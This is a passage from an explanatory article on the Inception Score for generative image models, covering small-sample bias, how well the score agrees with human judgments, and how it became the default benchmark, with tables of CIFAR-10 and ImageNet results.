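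The arithmetic is at least compatible with this. With exactly 100 effective classes in each split, the score would be only about 26, but a classifier also gives some probability to classes that are absent from the split. A score of 63 requires about 247 effective classes in the marginal. The marginal would have that many if 19% of the probability fell outside the split's 100 classes and spread evenly over the other 900. That is plausible for networks whose top prediction is wrong more than a fifth of the time, and Szegedy and colleagues deliberately trained Inception to leave some probability on every class.

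The standard deviations, around 8 points or 13% of the score, support the same explanation. Chong and Forsyth found a standard deviation of only 2.1 on a score of 93, or 2.3%, for random sets of 5,000 images from a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. Splits made up of different classes would vary more, since a block of dog breeds is harder to classify than a block of vehicles. All three networks also gave similar low scores, which suggests a shared cause, such as the order of the images.

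Generated images can have the same problem. If a researcher generates 50 images of each class in turn and doesn't shuffle them, a generator that makes perfectly recognisable images of 1,000 classes would score 100 instead of 1,000. TorchMetrics avoids this by assigning images to splits at random.

### Why small samples score too low

Using more splits lowers the average score, even when the images are shuffled. Barratt and Sharma scored 50,000 images with the PyTorch network and got 9.9147 with one split, 9.9091 with two and 9.8144 with 20. The images and their predicted probabilities were the same each time, and only the estimates of *p(y)* changed.

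The extreme case is a split with one image. Its average list is the image's own list, so the divergence is zero and the score is 1, however good the picture. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, prove directly what the comparison with habitats implied, that *m* images can't score above *m*. Each image supplies a fraction 1/*m* of the average, so $\hat p(k)$ is at least $p(k\mid x_i)/m$. It follows that

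$$\log\frac{p(k\mid x_i)}{\hat p(k)} \le \log m$$

for every image and class. Averaging these logarithms and exponentiating gives at most *m*. A set reaches the limit if the classifier is certain about every image and no two images share a class, which is possible only when *m* is no larger than the number of classes.

This limit doesn't affect a split of 5,000 images, because the score can't exceed about 1,000. But such a split has only about five images per ImageNet class, which Barratt and Sharma consider too few for a good estimate of *p(y)*.

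Chong and Forsyth worked out the size of the resulting error. They start with two classes. Let *P* be the true average probability of class 1 over all the images the generator could produce, and let $\hat P$ be the average over a sample of *N*. For the sample, the log score again splits into two entropies:

$$\log \mathrm{IS}_N = G(\hat P) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(y\mid x_i), \qquad G(u) = -u\log u - (1-u)\log(1-u)$$

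The mean over individual images is correct on average, as any sample mean is. The error comes from *G*, the entropy of a two-way split. Its graph is an arch (*G* is concave), so estimates of the split that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low give an entropy that is too low on average. For example, if the true split is half and half, the entropy is at the top of the arch, and an error in either direction lowers it.

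To find out how much lower, write $\hat P = P + \eta$, where *η* is the sampling error, and expand *G* around *P*:

$$G(P+\eta) \approx G(P) + \eta\,\log\frac{1-P}{P} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{P(1-P)}$$

The average of *η* is zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of *η*² is *C/N*, where *C* is the variance of *p*(1|*x*) from image to image. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,[G(\hat P)] \approx G(P) - \frac{C}{2N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(1-P)}$$

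The log score is therefore too low by an amount that is proportional to 1/*N* and also depends on the generator's *C* and *P*. Suppose one generator draws cats and dogs equally often and the classifier is certain about every picture. Then *P* is 0.5, *C* is 0.25, and the log score is too low by 0.5/*N*. If another generator also draws both equally often but the classifier gives each picture's main class a probability of only 80%, *C* is 0.09 and the error is 0.18/*N*. The error is larger for the generator with the clearer pictures, even when both are scored with the same number of images.

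(Taking the exponential has a slight effect in the opposite direction, because the average of several exponentials is higher than the exponential of their average. For the ImageNet BigGAN this adds only about 0.03% to the score.)

### How large is the error in practice?

The same expansion works for any number of classes and gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log \mathrm{IS}_N] \approx \log \mathrm{IS} - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,[p(k\mid x)]}{p(k)}$$

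A probability between 0 and 1 with mean *p(k)* has a variance of at most *p(k)*(1 − *p(k)*). Dividing each class's variance by *p(k)* and adding the results over all *K* classes gives at most *K* − 1. The error in the log score is therefore at most about (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) for a split of *N* images. With 1,000 classes, this limit is about 0.1 for a split of 5,000 images and 0.01 for all 50,000. The standard procedure, which uses splits of 5,000, can lower a score by up to roughly 10%. Using a single split would reduce the loss to 1% or less.

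Barratt and Sharma's figures for different numbers of splits fit this well. A straight line in 1/*N* through their results for one split and 20 splits predicts 9.9094 for two, and they measured 9.9091. The same line gives about 9.87 for the usual ten splits and 9.92 for an infinite sample. The standard procedure would therefore cost these images only about 0.05 points, or 0.5%. (Their comparison of networks gives 9.74 for ten splits with the PyTorch network, so the two sets of figures probably come from slightly different set-ups.)

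For scores around 10, changing the network can affect the score about 20 times as much as using a finite sample. The finite sample matters more for good ImageNet generators, where the classifier confidently assigns images to hundreds of different classes.

Chong and Forsyth's warning against comparing scores at a finite sample size is justified when the scores are a few percent apart. Their conclusion that no such comparison is reliable seems too strong for large gaps. If two ImageNet generators score 90 and 150 under the same procedure, an error of at most about 10% can't account for the difference. Chong and Forsyth's example of a reversed ranking also uses FID rather than the Inception Score, and it compares two copies of the same architecture that swap places as the number of images changes.

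### Correcting for the sample size

Because the error is nearly proportional to 1/*N*, Chong and Forsyth can estimate the score that a generator would get with infinitely many images. They generate 50,000 images and compute the score for 15 subsets, ranging from 5,000 images to the full set. They plot these scores against 1/*N*, fit a straight line, and read off its value where 1/*N* is zero. They space the subset sizes evenly in *N* because even spacing in 1/*N* would put most of the points at small sample sizes, where scores are noisiest.

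No one can check the extrapolated score against an infinite sample, so Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the score for 100,000, then generated 100,000 and measured the actual score. Over 50 repetitions with BigGANs trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the predictions were close to the measured scores.

They also used Sobol sequences to choose the generator's noise vectors. The sequences cover the space more evenly than independent random points, which leave some regions crowded and others empty. Over 50 sets of 5,000 images from the ImageNet BigGAN, the score averaged 92.96 (standard deviation 2.14) with ordinary random noise and 93.21 (standard deviation 1.64) with one version of the Sobol method.

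The narrower spread is a more convincing benefit than the higher average, which Chong and Forsyth read as a sign of lower bias. The difference of 0.25 between the averages is small enough to be chance with 50 repetitions, and another version of the method averaged 92.89, slightly below the average with ordinary noise. If the approximate limit of 10% holds, BigGAN's infinite-sample score is at most about 103.

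Barratt and Sharma proposed dropping the exponential and estimating *p(y)* once from all the images. With both changes, the average divergence is the same however the images are divided, but the error from having only 50,000 images remains.

By Chong and Forsyth's argument, any score that estimates *p(y)* from its own finite sample is biased. TensorFlow GAN's *inception_metrics.py* (2024), which uses the same weights as the original code, describes its estimate as unbiased even when the images are processed in batches, but this can be true only in the sense that batching adds no further error.

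### Current practice

Libraries have mostly kept the original procedure. TorchMetrics and OpenMMLab resize images to 299 by 299 pixels, default to ten splits, and return a mean and standard deviation. Barratt's code defaults to one split, although its built-in example uses ten. In the code's instructions, Barratt recommends against using the score at all.

Using the same network in different libraries has become easier. OpenMMLab links to a PyTorch copy of the 2015 TensorFlow network and warns that PyTorch's own weights may give significantly different results. TorchMetrics relies on the torch-fidelity package for its default network. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses the same package to compute FID and describes the package's network as a PyTorch translation of the TensorFlow model.

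For ImageNet, many recent papers reuse the evaluation code released with ADM, an image generator from 2021. That code scores consecutive groups of 5,000 images and returns only the mean score. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) follows this protocol strictly, including its reference images. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (Balmaseda, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses the same protocol with 50,000 samples and reports scores without a spread or a correction for sample size.

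Guidance is a technique that steers generation more strongly. Without it, their model scores 118.4 and a competing model called RCG scores 93.4, a gap much larger than a finite sample could cause. With guidance, their model scores 162.1 and RCG scores 164.1. That 1.2% difference could come from the choice of random noise, and we can't tell whether it does from a single score for each model.

Researchers also differ in how they choose class labels for generators that need them. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) generates exactly 50 images for each ImageNet class, while other papers draw 50,000 labels at random. It found that equal numbers improved the FID of every method it tested, so it re-evaluated earlier models the same way. It doesn't report this comparison for the Inception Score, but equal numbers should raise that too, because random labels make the marginal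 slightly uneven. By the same approximation as before, the gain would be at most about 1%.

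## Does a higher score mean better-looking images?

Only experiments can show whether people find higher-scoring images more realistic. Salimans and colleagues reported that the score "correlates very well with human judgment". Their evidence was an experiment with Mechanical Turk workers and a comparison of six versions of their own GAN, both on CIFAR-10.

### The Mechanical Turk experiments

The workers saw images, half real and half generated, and had to say which were which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With images from the best CIFAR-10 generator, the workers were right 78.7% of the time. The researchers themselves got more than 95% right, and suspected that the workers didn't know CIFAR-10 well enough or weren't motivated enough.

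To validate the score, Salimans and colleagues then kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score. The workers' accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.4%, about a quarter of the way to chance. If half the images were still real and the workers judged those as well as before, their accuracy on the generated ones must have fallen by 14.6 points, twice as much.

The paper doesn't give the number of votes behind either percentage. In a similar test on MNIST digits, the workers cast 2,000 votes. If each CIFAR-10 percentage also came from 2,000 independent votes, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a fall of 7.3 points would be very unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 votes each, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and the evidence for a real fall would be much weaker.

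Nor does the paper explain how the researchers ranked single images. The formula applies to a set, and an image scored alone always gets 1. They may have used each image's own divergence from the average list, which is

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr) = \sum_k p(k\mid x)\log\frac{1}{p(k)} \;-\; H_x$$

where $H_x$ is the entropy of that image's label distribution. They may also have used $H_x$ alone. The two methods can pick different images. If the classifier is certain about an image, $H_x$ is zero whatever the label is, but the divergence is 4.61 nats for a label that makes up 1% of the average list and 6.91 nats for one that makes up 0.1%. Ranking by divergence would therefore fill the top 1% with confidently labelled images of unusual classes.

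With either method, the experiment tests only the confidence half of the score, because a worker who judges one image at a time can't tell whether the set is varied. It also compares images from a single generator, while researchers mostly use the score to compare different generators, which is harder. One generator might produce objects that are easy to label but have obvious flaws, while another produces subtler, more convincing images that the classifier labels less confidently. The classifier's confidence could pick out the best images from each generator and still rank the two generators in the wrong order.

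### Removing one technique at a time

For the second part of the evidence, Salimans and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of their system to see how much each contributed. They scored 50,000 images from each version.

| Version | What changed | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | | 11.24 ± 0.12 |
| Full method | Every technique in the paper except feature matching and historical averaging | 8.09 ± 0.07 |
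| −VBN+BN | Ordinary batch normalisation in the generator instead of the "virtual" kind | 7.54 ± 0.07 |
| −L+HA | No class labels in training, but historical averaging added | 6.86 ± 0.06 |
| −LS | No label smoothing | 6.83 ± 0.06 |
| −L | No class labels in training | 4.36 ± 0.04 |
| −MBF | No minibatch features | 3.87 ± 0.03 |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch, so each generated image depends on the others in its batch. Virtual batch normalisation reduces this dependence by using a fixed reference batch throughout training. Historical averaging penalises parameters that move far from their past average. Label smoothing trains the discriminator to output a value such as 0.9, instead of 1, for real images. The minibatch features, which minibatch discrimination gives to the discriminator, contain information about how similar the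 images are to one another.

Removing the minibatch features cut the score by more than half, the largest drop in the table. This fits the claim that the score detects mode collapse. Without these features, which are designed to prevent collapse, the generator should produce fewer kinds of image, lowering the effective number of classes and therefore the score. Salimans and colleagues report that every model with even partial collapse scored relatively low, and that historical averaging couldn't make up for the missing minibatch features.

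But the low score alone doesn't show that the model collapsed. The score could also fall from 8.09 to 3.87 if the classifier became about twice as uncertain about each image. The version without labels scored almost as low, at 4.36, and the researchers describe its problem as considerably reduced sample quality. They don't report the two entropies separately, so readers have to look at the printed samples to see what went wrong in each case.

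Smaller differences in the table mean less. The scores of 6.86 and 6.83 are effectively tied. The ± figures leave out variation between training runs, so training each version again might have changed the order of those with similar scores.

### How strong was the 2016 evidence?

Salimans and colleagues repeatedly say the score has a high correlation with human judgment, but they give no correlation coefficient or plot of scores against ratings. Calculating a coefficient would require a human rating for each generator, and the paper gives the workers' accuracy for only one CIFAR-10 generator. The workers also judged MNIST digits, but the paper reports no Inception Scores for those.

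The comparison between generators therefore covers six versions of one GAN, trained on one dataset and judged by the people who built them. They write that "in our opinion" the score agrees with their subjective judgment of the images, but they describe no blind rating. They use the same table to argue that their techniques work, since removing them lowers the score. That argument is circular unless someone has judged the images independently of the score.

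"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" offers a plausible reason why the score agrees with human ratings. Training with class labels unexpectedly made the images look better to human raters. The paper's explanation is that human vision is strongly attuned to features that help identify an object and less sensitive to local details that don't. A classifier trained to name objects should depend on similar features, so its confidence should rise and fall with people's impressions. But training with labels might also raise the classifier's confidence directly, by pushing the generator towards images that are easy to classify. The score could then overstate the improvement in appearance.

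Later papers often repeated the claim as an established result. Barratt and Sharma, who criticise the score on many other grounds, write that it had been shown to correlate well with human ratings, though they specify that the images were from CIFAR-10.

### Tests with known answers

One way to test a metric without human raters is to damage a set of images in a known way and check that the metric gets worse. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, did this with photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset and of bedrooms from LSUN. They replaced the Inception network with ResNet-34, another ImageNet classifier, so that every metric in the study used the same network. They reported the score as

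$$\mathrm{RIS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{IS}}{\mathrm{IS}_0}$$

where IS₀ is the score of the real training images. Lower values are better, as they are for most of the other metrics.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues mixed real images with images from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, in sets of 2,000. A useful metric should get worse as the share of generated images grows. The Inception Score got worse for faces but improved for bedrooms. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because the score doesn't suit images outside the ImageNet categories.

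They also simulated two ways a generator can lose variety. They sorted the real images into 50 clusters, then replaced more and more of the clusters with their central points, so that many different images became one. The score got worse, which supports the 2016 claim about collapse. In the other simulation, they removed whole clusters and filled the gaps with real images from the remaining clusters. The score barely changed, even when almost all the clusters were gone. A generator could therefore leave out most of such a dataset without noticeably worsening its score.

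Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the score has a "reasonable correlation" with quality and diversity. Their experiments only partly support this, and none used human ratings. The researchers were wary of human ratings as a standard because people tend to judge how each picture looks and overlook whether the whole set resembles the data.

In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022), Betzalel, Penso and colleagues compared the score with a mathematical measure of how closely a model matches its training data. This measure normally can't be calculated exactly because the true distribution of photographs is unknown. They therefore replaced real photographs with 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a model that can calculate the probability of any image it generates.

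They trained four versions of PixelSnail and two of VD-VAE on 70,000 of these images. Both types of model allow likelihoods to be calculated or closely estimated. After every five passes through the data, they saved a copy of each model and estimated the KL divergence between Image-GPT's distribution and the model's, in both directions. These divergences compare probabilities of whole images, while the KL divergence in the Inception Score compares class probabilities.

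They then used Kendall's τ to measure how well each metric's ranking of the models agreed with the ranking by divergence. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association.

| Metric | τ with KL from data to model | Pairs in the same order | τ with KL from model to data |
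|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 0.589 | 79% | 0.524 |
| Inception Score, extrapolated to infinite samples | 0.468 | 73% | 0.431 |
| FID | 0.703 | 85% | 0.634 |
| FID, extrapolated to infinite samples | 0.810 | 90% | 0.727 |

The percentages are calculated from τ, assuming no ties. The Inception Score ordered about four in five pairs the same way as the KL divergence, which is much better than chance but worse than FID. Chong and Forsyth proposed the extrapolation to correct for small samples. It made FID agree more with the divergences but made the Inception Score agree less, so small-sample bias can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

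Betzalel and colleagues also found that after 15 to 20 passes through the training data, the Inception Score kept jumping while the divergences changed slowly, and that models with very similar divergences could get very different scores. They recommend that researchers stop using the score.

This was a demanding test because the ranking comparison covered only models with 15 to 45 passes of training, and differences are easier to detect at earlier stages. It also measured something somewhat different from the 2016 experiments. KL divergence from data to model is closely tied to likelihood, and Theis and colleagues had already shown that a model can have an excellent likelihood while nearly all its samples are static. The mismatch is therefore evidence against using the score to measure how well a model fits its data, but only weak evidence about whether the images look good. The comparison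 also included no GANs, the models for which the score was invented.

### Tests with human judges

Some later studies asked people to judge the images. In *Synthetic-Neuroscore*, Wang, She and colleagues (2019) showed 12 participants real faces and faces from three GANs while studying brain responses to generated images. The less often people identify a generator's images as generated, the more realistic the images are.

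| Generator | Participants' accuracy | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99.5% | 2.27 |
| BEGAN | 82.4% | 1.75 |
| PROGAN | 70.5% | 2.38 |

The Inception Score ranked PROGAN first, as the participants did, but it put DCGAN above BEGAN, even though people almost never mistook a DCGAN face for a real one. FID also ranked DCGAN above BEGAN. A random ranking of three generators would put the best one first a third of the time, so the correct first place is weak support for the score. The error in ranking DCGAN is more informative because the gap in human accuracy is so large, but it concerns only faces. (The scores here are calculated from the rounded inverses in the paper.)

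Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019) describe the Inception Score and FID as heuristics that don't correlate well with human judgment in *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*. They used human labels to train a predictor of realism from activations inside the Inception network. It predicted people's ratings with 66% accuracy, which was also how often the raters agreed with one another. The activations therefore seem to contain information about realism that the network's final class probabilities may not preserve. Because the raters agreed only modestly, a fair test of any metric needs many judgments for each generator.

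*HYPE* (2019) introduced a standard procedure for collecting such judgments. People see real and generated images, and a generator's rating is the percentage of images they misjudge. For three GANs and five ImageNet classes, the rank correlation with this rating was −0.282 for FID and −0.377 for the Kernel Inception Distance, which also compares Inception features from real and generated images. Lower values of both metrics are better, so the correlations are in the right direction, but neither is strong. These results aren't for the Inception Score itself, but they suggest that using an ImageNet classifier doesn't guarantee that a metric will agree with people, even on ImageNet classes.

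*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reported the broadest test of the Inception Score against human judgment. It applied an adapted version of the *HYPE* procedure to 41 generators: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, nine on the FFHQ dataset of faces and eight on LSUN bedrooms. The generators included GANs, diffusion models (which create images by gradually removing noise) and several other types. The 1,036 participants gave more than 207,000 answers.

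At least 25 people judged each generator. Each person first did 40 practice trials, then judged 100 real and 100 generated images, and learned the correct answer after every trial. This design addressed the unfamiliarity that may have affected the 2016 workers. Feedback had changed the 2016 results drastically, but in preliminary experiments Stein and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and second halves of the test, probably because most of the learning had happened during practice.

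The largest study found that the Inception Score did not correlate strongly with human judgments on any dataset more complex than CIFAR-10. This is compatible with the 2016 claim by Salimans and colleagues, which they had tested only on CIFAR-10, but it does not support extending that claim to ImageNet, bedrooms or faces.

The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect how much the generators differed in quality. Almost any reasonable metric can separate very bad images from very good ones, and correlations usually shrink when the items being compared are more alike. People misjudged 8.8% of the images when tested on the worst CIFAR-10 model and 43.7% when tested on the best, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On ImageNet the range was narrower, from 15.3% to 33.0%.

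The narrower range can't be the whole explanation, because other metrics did better with the same generators and human answers. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, reuse the human data from 2023 and list correlations for many metrics, though not for the Inception Score. On CIFAR-10, FID had a correlation of −0.96 with the human error rate, which is almost perfect agreement. On ImageNet the correlation was +0.37, so generators with better FIDs tended to fool people less often. Replacing FID's Inception network with DINOv2, a newer network trained on a much larger set of unlabeled images, changed the ImageNet correlation to −0.76.

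Changing only the network turned a misleading ranking of ImageNet generators into a fairly good one. The Inception Score uses only the class probabilities from the network that produced the misleading ranking, so it probably has the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, a large gap in score is reasonable evidence that people would see a difference in quality. On ImageNet, where researchers now report the score most often, a higher score doesn't justify that conclusion without human ratings.

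## Why did it become the default metric for image generators?

In 2018, Barratt and Sharma called the Inception Score the "most widely used metric for evaluating image-generating models". They give no count of papers, but the best-known GAN papers of the period are consistent with their claim. AC-GAN lists a record score on CIFAR-10 among its contributions, and the progressive-growing and BigGAN papers report record scores in their abstracts.

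Researchers seldom explained why they chose the Inception Score. The clearest explanation is in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, the BigGAN paper, which acknowledges that the score and the newer FID have "notable flaws" but uses them as approximate measures of quality and "to enable comparison against previous work". Other reasons have to be inferred from the score's advantages and how people used it.

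### What the score offered

In 2016, the Inception Score had no agreed metric to compete with. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) notes that earlier papers on ImageNet generators reported log-likelihoods, which it describes as a coarse and potentially inaccurate measure of image quality. The alternative was to inspect samples by eye, which *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) calls tedious, difficult and subjective.

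Researchers can compute the Inception Score from a generator's images alone, whereas some other measures depend on how a particular model works. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), for example, replaces the usual discriminator with a "critic" that estimates how far the generated images are from the real ones. The critic's loss seems to track image quality, but researchers can't use it to compare a WGAN with a model that has no such critic. Barratt and Sharma make the same point about measures that work only within one family of models.

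Doing without human raters also made much larger experiments possible. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) wanted to show that their method, WGAN-GP, would work with almost any network design. They drew 200 designs at random, varying the depth, number of filters and other settings, and trained each on small ImageNet pictures, once as a standard GAN and once as a WGAN-GP. They counted a run as a success if its Inception Score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 5, WGAN-GP succeeded with 189 designs and the standard GAN with 42.

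Gulrajani and colleagues' experiment produced 400 generators. Salimans and colleagues had collected 2,000 human votes for their MNIST test, and at that rate, evaluating all 400 generators would have taken 800,000 votes. Gulrajani and colleagues also plotted the score throughout training. With human raters, every point on the curve would have required a new round of voting.

The score was also easy to set up. Salimans and colleagues linked to the trained network in a footnote and promised to release their code. Other laboratories were using that code within months, including Odena and colleagues, who modified the network supplied with it for their own measurements. The formula needs no real images for comparison, though this was probably a minor advantage, since anyone working on CIFAR-10 already had the dataset.

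Finally, the score came with a claim that it agreed with human judgment. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) repeats the claim when describing the score, alongside a list of its drawbacks. A published claim like this probably reassured researchers choosing a metric, although no paper here says that it determined their choice.

### How published scores made the metric hard to drop

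Odena and colleagues evaluated AC-GAN, which generates images of a requested class, by checking whether the Inception network recognised that class. The network identified the correct class for 10.1% of AC-GAN's ImageNet pictures, compared with 81% of real photographs. They explain in a footnote that they preferred this accuracy to the Inception Score because it is easier to interpret, can be calculated for each class, and tests whether the generator drew what was requested.

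"Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs" used the Inception Score to compare AC-GAN with earlier work on CIFAR-10, following the 2016 procedure. AC-GAN scored 8.25, above the previous best of 8.09 from Salimans and colleagues. Classification accuracy was less practical as a general metric because it requires a generator that takes class labels and a classifier that knows those classes.

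Once a few scores had been published, a new paper could compare its model with others without running them. The CIFAR-10 table in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* has 14 entries, two of them new and 12 taken from earlier papers. Three of those 12 are for models whose own papers didn't report the score, so someone else had computed it. One of the three is DCGAN, which was published in 2015, before the score existed. A researcher who switched to another metric would have had to obtain or retrain all these models to build a similar table.

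Copying also introduced inconsistencies. Gulrajani and colleagues give 8.42 for WGAN-GP with class labels, while Karras and colleagues give 8.67, perhaps from a different version of the paper. *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) gives 11.95 for real CIFAR-10 images instead of the usual 11.24. For the 2016 GAN without labels, it lists a score of 4.36, while Karras and colleagues and Gulrajani and colleagues list 6.86, the score of the version with historical averaging. The choice matters because one of the paper's new models scored 4.62, above the first score but far below the second.

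### The record on CIFAR-10

The main CIFAR-10 results from 2016 to 2018 fall into two groups, depending on whether training used class labels. The percentages compare each score with 11.24, the score of the real images.

| Year | Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Salimans and colleagues' GAN | 6.86 (61%) | 8.09 (72%) |
| 2016 | AC-GAN | | 8.25 (73%) |
| 2016 | SGAN | | 8.59 (76%) |
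| 2017 | Denoising feature matching | 7.72 (69%) | |
| 2017 | WGAN-GP | 7.86 (70%) | 8.42 (75%) |
| 2017 | Splitting GAN | 7.90 (70%) | 8.87 (79%) |
| 2017 | Progressive growing, best run | 8.80 (78%) | |
| 2017 | Progressive growing, average of ten runs | 8.56 (76%) | |
| 2018 | Spectral normalisation | 8.22 (73%) | |
| 2018 | BigGAN | | 9.22 (82%) |

(The figures for SGAN, denoising feature matching and Splitting GAN are those that Karras and colleagues list.)

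For models trained with labels, the gap to the real images' score shrank from 3.15 points to 2.02 in about two years. Most of the steps were small. Among models trained without labels, Splitting GAN beat WGAN-GP by 0.04. The choice of generated images alone could explain that difference, because its standard error, estimated from the spread between splits, is also about 0.04.

The 0.16 gap between AC-GAN and the 2016 record is too large for that explanation, but it could reflect tuning or a lucky training run. Odena and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings, picked the model with the highest Inception Score, and reported its score on 25,000 new images. Using new images removed the advantage of a lucky set of images, but the chosen model could still have benefited from a lucky training run.

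Karras and colleagues show how much a lucky run can raise the score. Their method, progressive growing, starts with tiny images and adds layers to both networks as the resolution increases. The score of 8.80 in their abstract came from their best run. Ten runs from different random starting weights averaged 8.56, which they call "much more meaningful" because "one can be lucky with individual runs (as we were)".

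The gap of 0.24 is bigger than AC-GAN's whole improvement on the 2016 record. If the ± figure of 0.06 is the standard deviation of the ten runs, none of them can have scored more than about 0.17 above the average, so the record must have come from some other run.

Unlabelled GANs tend to produce "ghosts", images that fall between two classes. Karras and colleagues consider ghosts the main reason these GANs score lower than labelled ones. They reduced the ghosts in the paper's CIFAR-10 model by changing a constant in the WGAN-GP penalty from 1 to 750, which they hadn't tried on any other dataset. The change may have improved the images, but nobody could tell from the score how much of the record came from the constant and how much from progressive growing.

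### What the CIFAR-10 table compared

Each entry in such a table combines a training method with a network design, a training budget and some tuning. WGAN-GP, for example, introduced a penalty that discourages the critic's output from changing too steeply as the image changes, which makes training more stable. Gulrajani and colleagues write that with equivalent network designs, it produces images of about the same quality as a standard GAN. They set their record of 7.86 by using the extra stability to search through more designs, and settled on a ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts between layers.

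Other laboratories got much lower scores from the same method with other networks. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured 6.68 with a plain convolutional network. *Metric Learning-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) reports 6.07 in a comparison where every model has the same architecture. The gap between 6.07 and 7.86 is larger than the rise in unlabelled scores from the 2016 GAN to the average run of progressive growing.

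Baseline scores varied even more. DCGAN scores 6.16 in one table and 6.64 in another. In *Metric Learning-based Generative Adversarial Network* it scores 1.03, almost the lowest possible value, because it failed to train. A new method could look much better or worse depending on which of these scores it was compared with.

Experiments within a single paper are more informative. Spectral normalisation divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input, so that the discriminator can't react too sharply to small changes. Miyato and colleagues tested it against several alternatives with the same plain network:

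| Method | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 6.27 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.68 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 7.40 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 |
| Spectral normalisation with a different loss | 7.58 |

The advantage over WGAN-GP is substantial, but the 0.02 advantage over orthonormal regularisation is too small to matter. Changing the network to a ResNet raised the score from 7.58 to 8.22, four times the gain from changing the loss. The ResNet score is an average over several training runs, so it is fairer to compare it with progressive growing's average of 8.56 than with its record of 8.80. The paper's table includes neither progressive growing score.

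CIFAR-10 may also make GANs look closer to real images than they were. Miyato and colleagues tested their method on STL-10, which has slightly larger and more varied photographs. Their best generator scored 9.10, while the real images scored 26.08.

### The record on ImageNet

ImageNet was a much harder test. Salimans and colleagues trained a GAN on all 1,000 classes at 128 by 128 pixels, and it produced animals with recognisable fur, eyes and noses, but in the wrong places. Scores at that resolution later rose much faster than those on CIFAR-10, though real training photographs score 233.

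| Year | Model | Inception Score | Share of real-data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AC-GAN, retrained | 28.5 | 12% |
| 2018 | Projection discriminator | 29.7 | 13% |
| 2018 | Projection discriminator, longer training | 36.8 | 16% |
| 2018 | Self-attention GAN | 52.5 | 23% |
| 2018 | BigGAN | 166.5 | 71% |

The AC-GAN figure comes from *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (Miyato and Koyama, 2018), since AC-GAN's own paper gives no Inception Score for ImageNet. Odena and colleagues had trained 100 separate AC-GANs on ten classes each. Miyato and Koyama built a single AC-GAN for all 1,000 classes to compare with their own model. It collapsed before the end of training, so they reported its peak score. *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) lists that score, 28.5, under the name of Odena and colleagues, and the table doesn't show that someone else built and trained the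 model.

The projection discriminator multiplies the image features by a learned vector for the image's class, instead of attaching the class label to the features. With the same amount of training, it reached an Inception Score of 29.7, compared with 21.1 for attaching the label. The comparison is fair because the rest of the network was the same. The advantage over AC-GAN was only 1.2 points. Almost doubling the training time raised the projection discriminator's score by another 7.1 points.

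BigGAN's improvement came largely from scale. Its developers started with the self-attention GAN, which scored 52.52. Making the training batches eight times larger raised the score by 46%, to 76.85. Making each layer 50% wider raised it by another 21%, to 92.98. They trained on 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips, which few other laboratories could afford.

BigGAN's Inception Score averaged about 99 after all the changes to the model. The published 166.5 also depended on truncation, which restricts the generator's noise after training and directly raises the score. The researchers could adjust the truncation until BigGAN's score matched that of ImageNet's validation photographs, which probably explains why its headline scores at all three resolutions are within 1% of the photographs' scores.

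### Text, sound and video

The score soon spread to other kinds of images. *On Self Modulation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports it for bedrooms and celebrity faces as well as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers also adopted it early for text-to-image generators, which produce a picture from a written description. The paper that introduced StackGAN, one of the first GANs to do this well, scores pictures of birds and flowers using an Inception network retrained on those subjects.

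Their successors kept using the metric, which produced another series of comparable scores. *SegAttnGAN* (2020) modifies an earlier text-to-image model, AttnGAN, and raises its score on a dataset of bird photographs by 11%, from 4.36 to 4.82. The formula doesn't use the text, so a generator that ignored the description could score just as well. The paper also reports R-precision, which measures whether an image matches its description. The two models are almost equal on that measure, so the higher Inception Score came with no clear gain in following the text.

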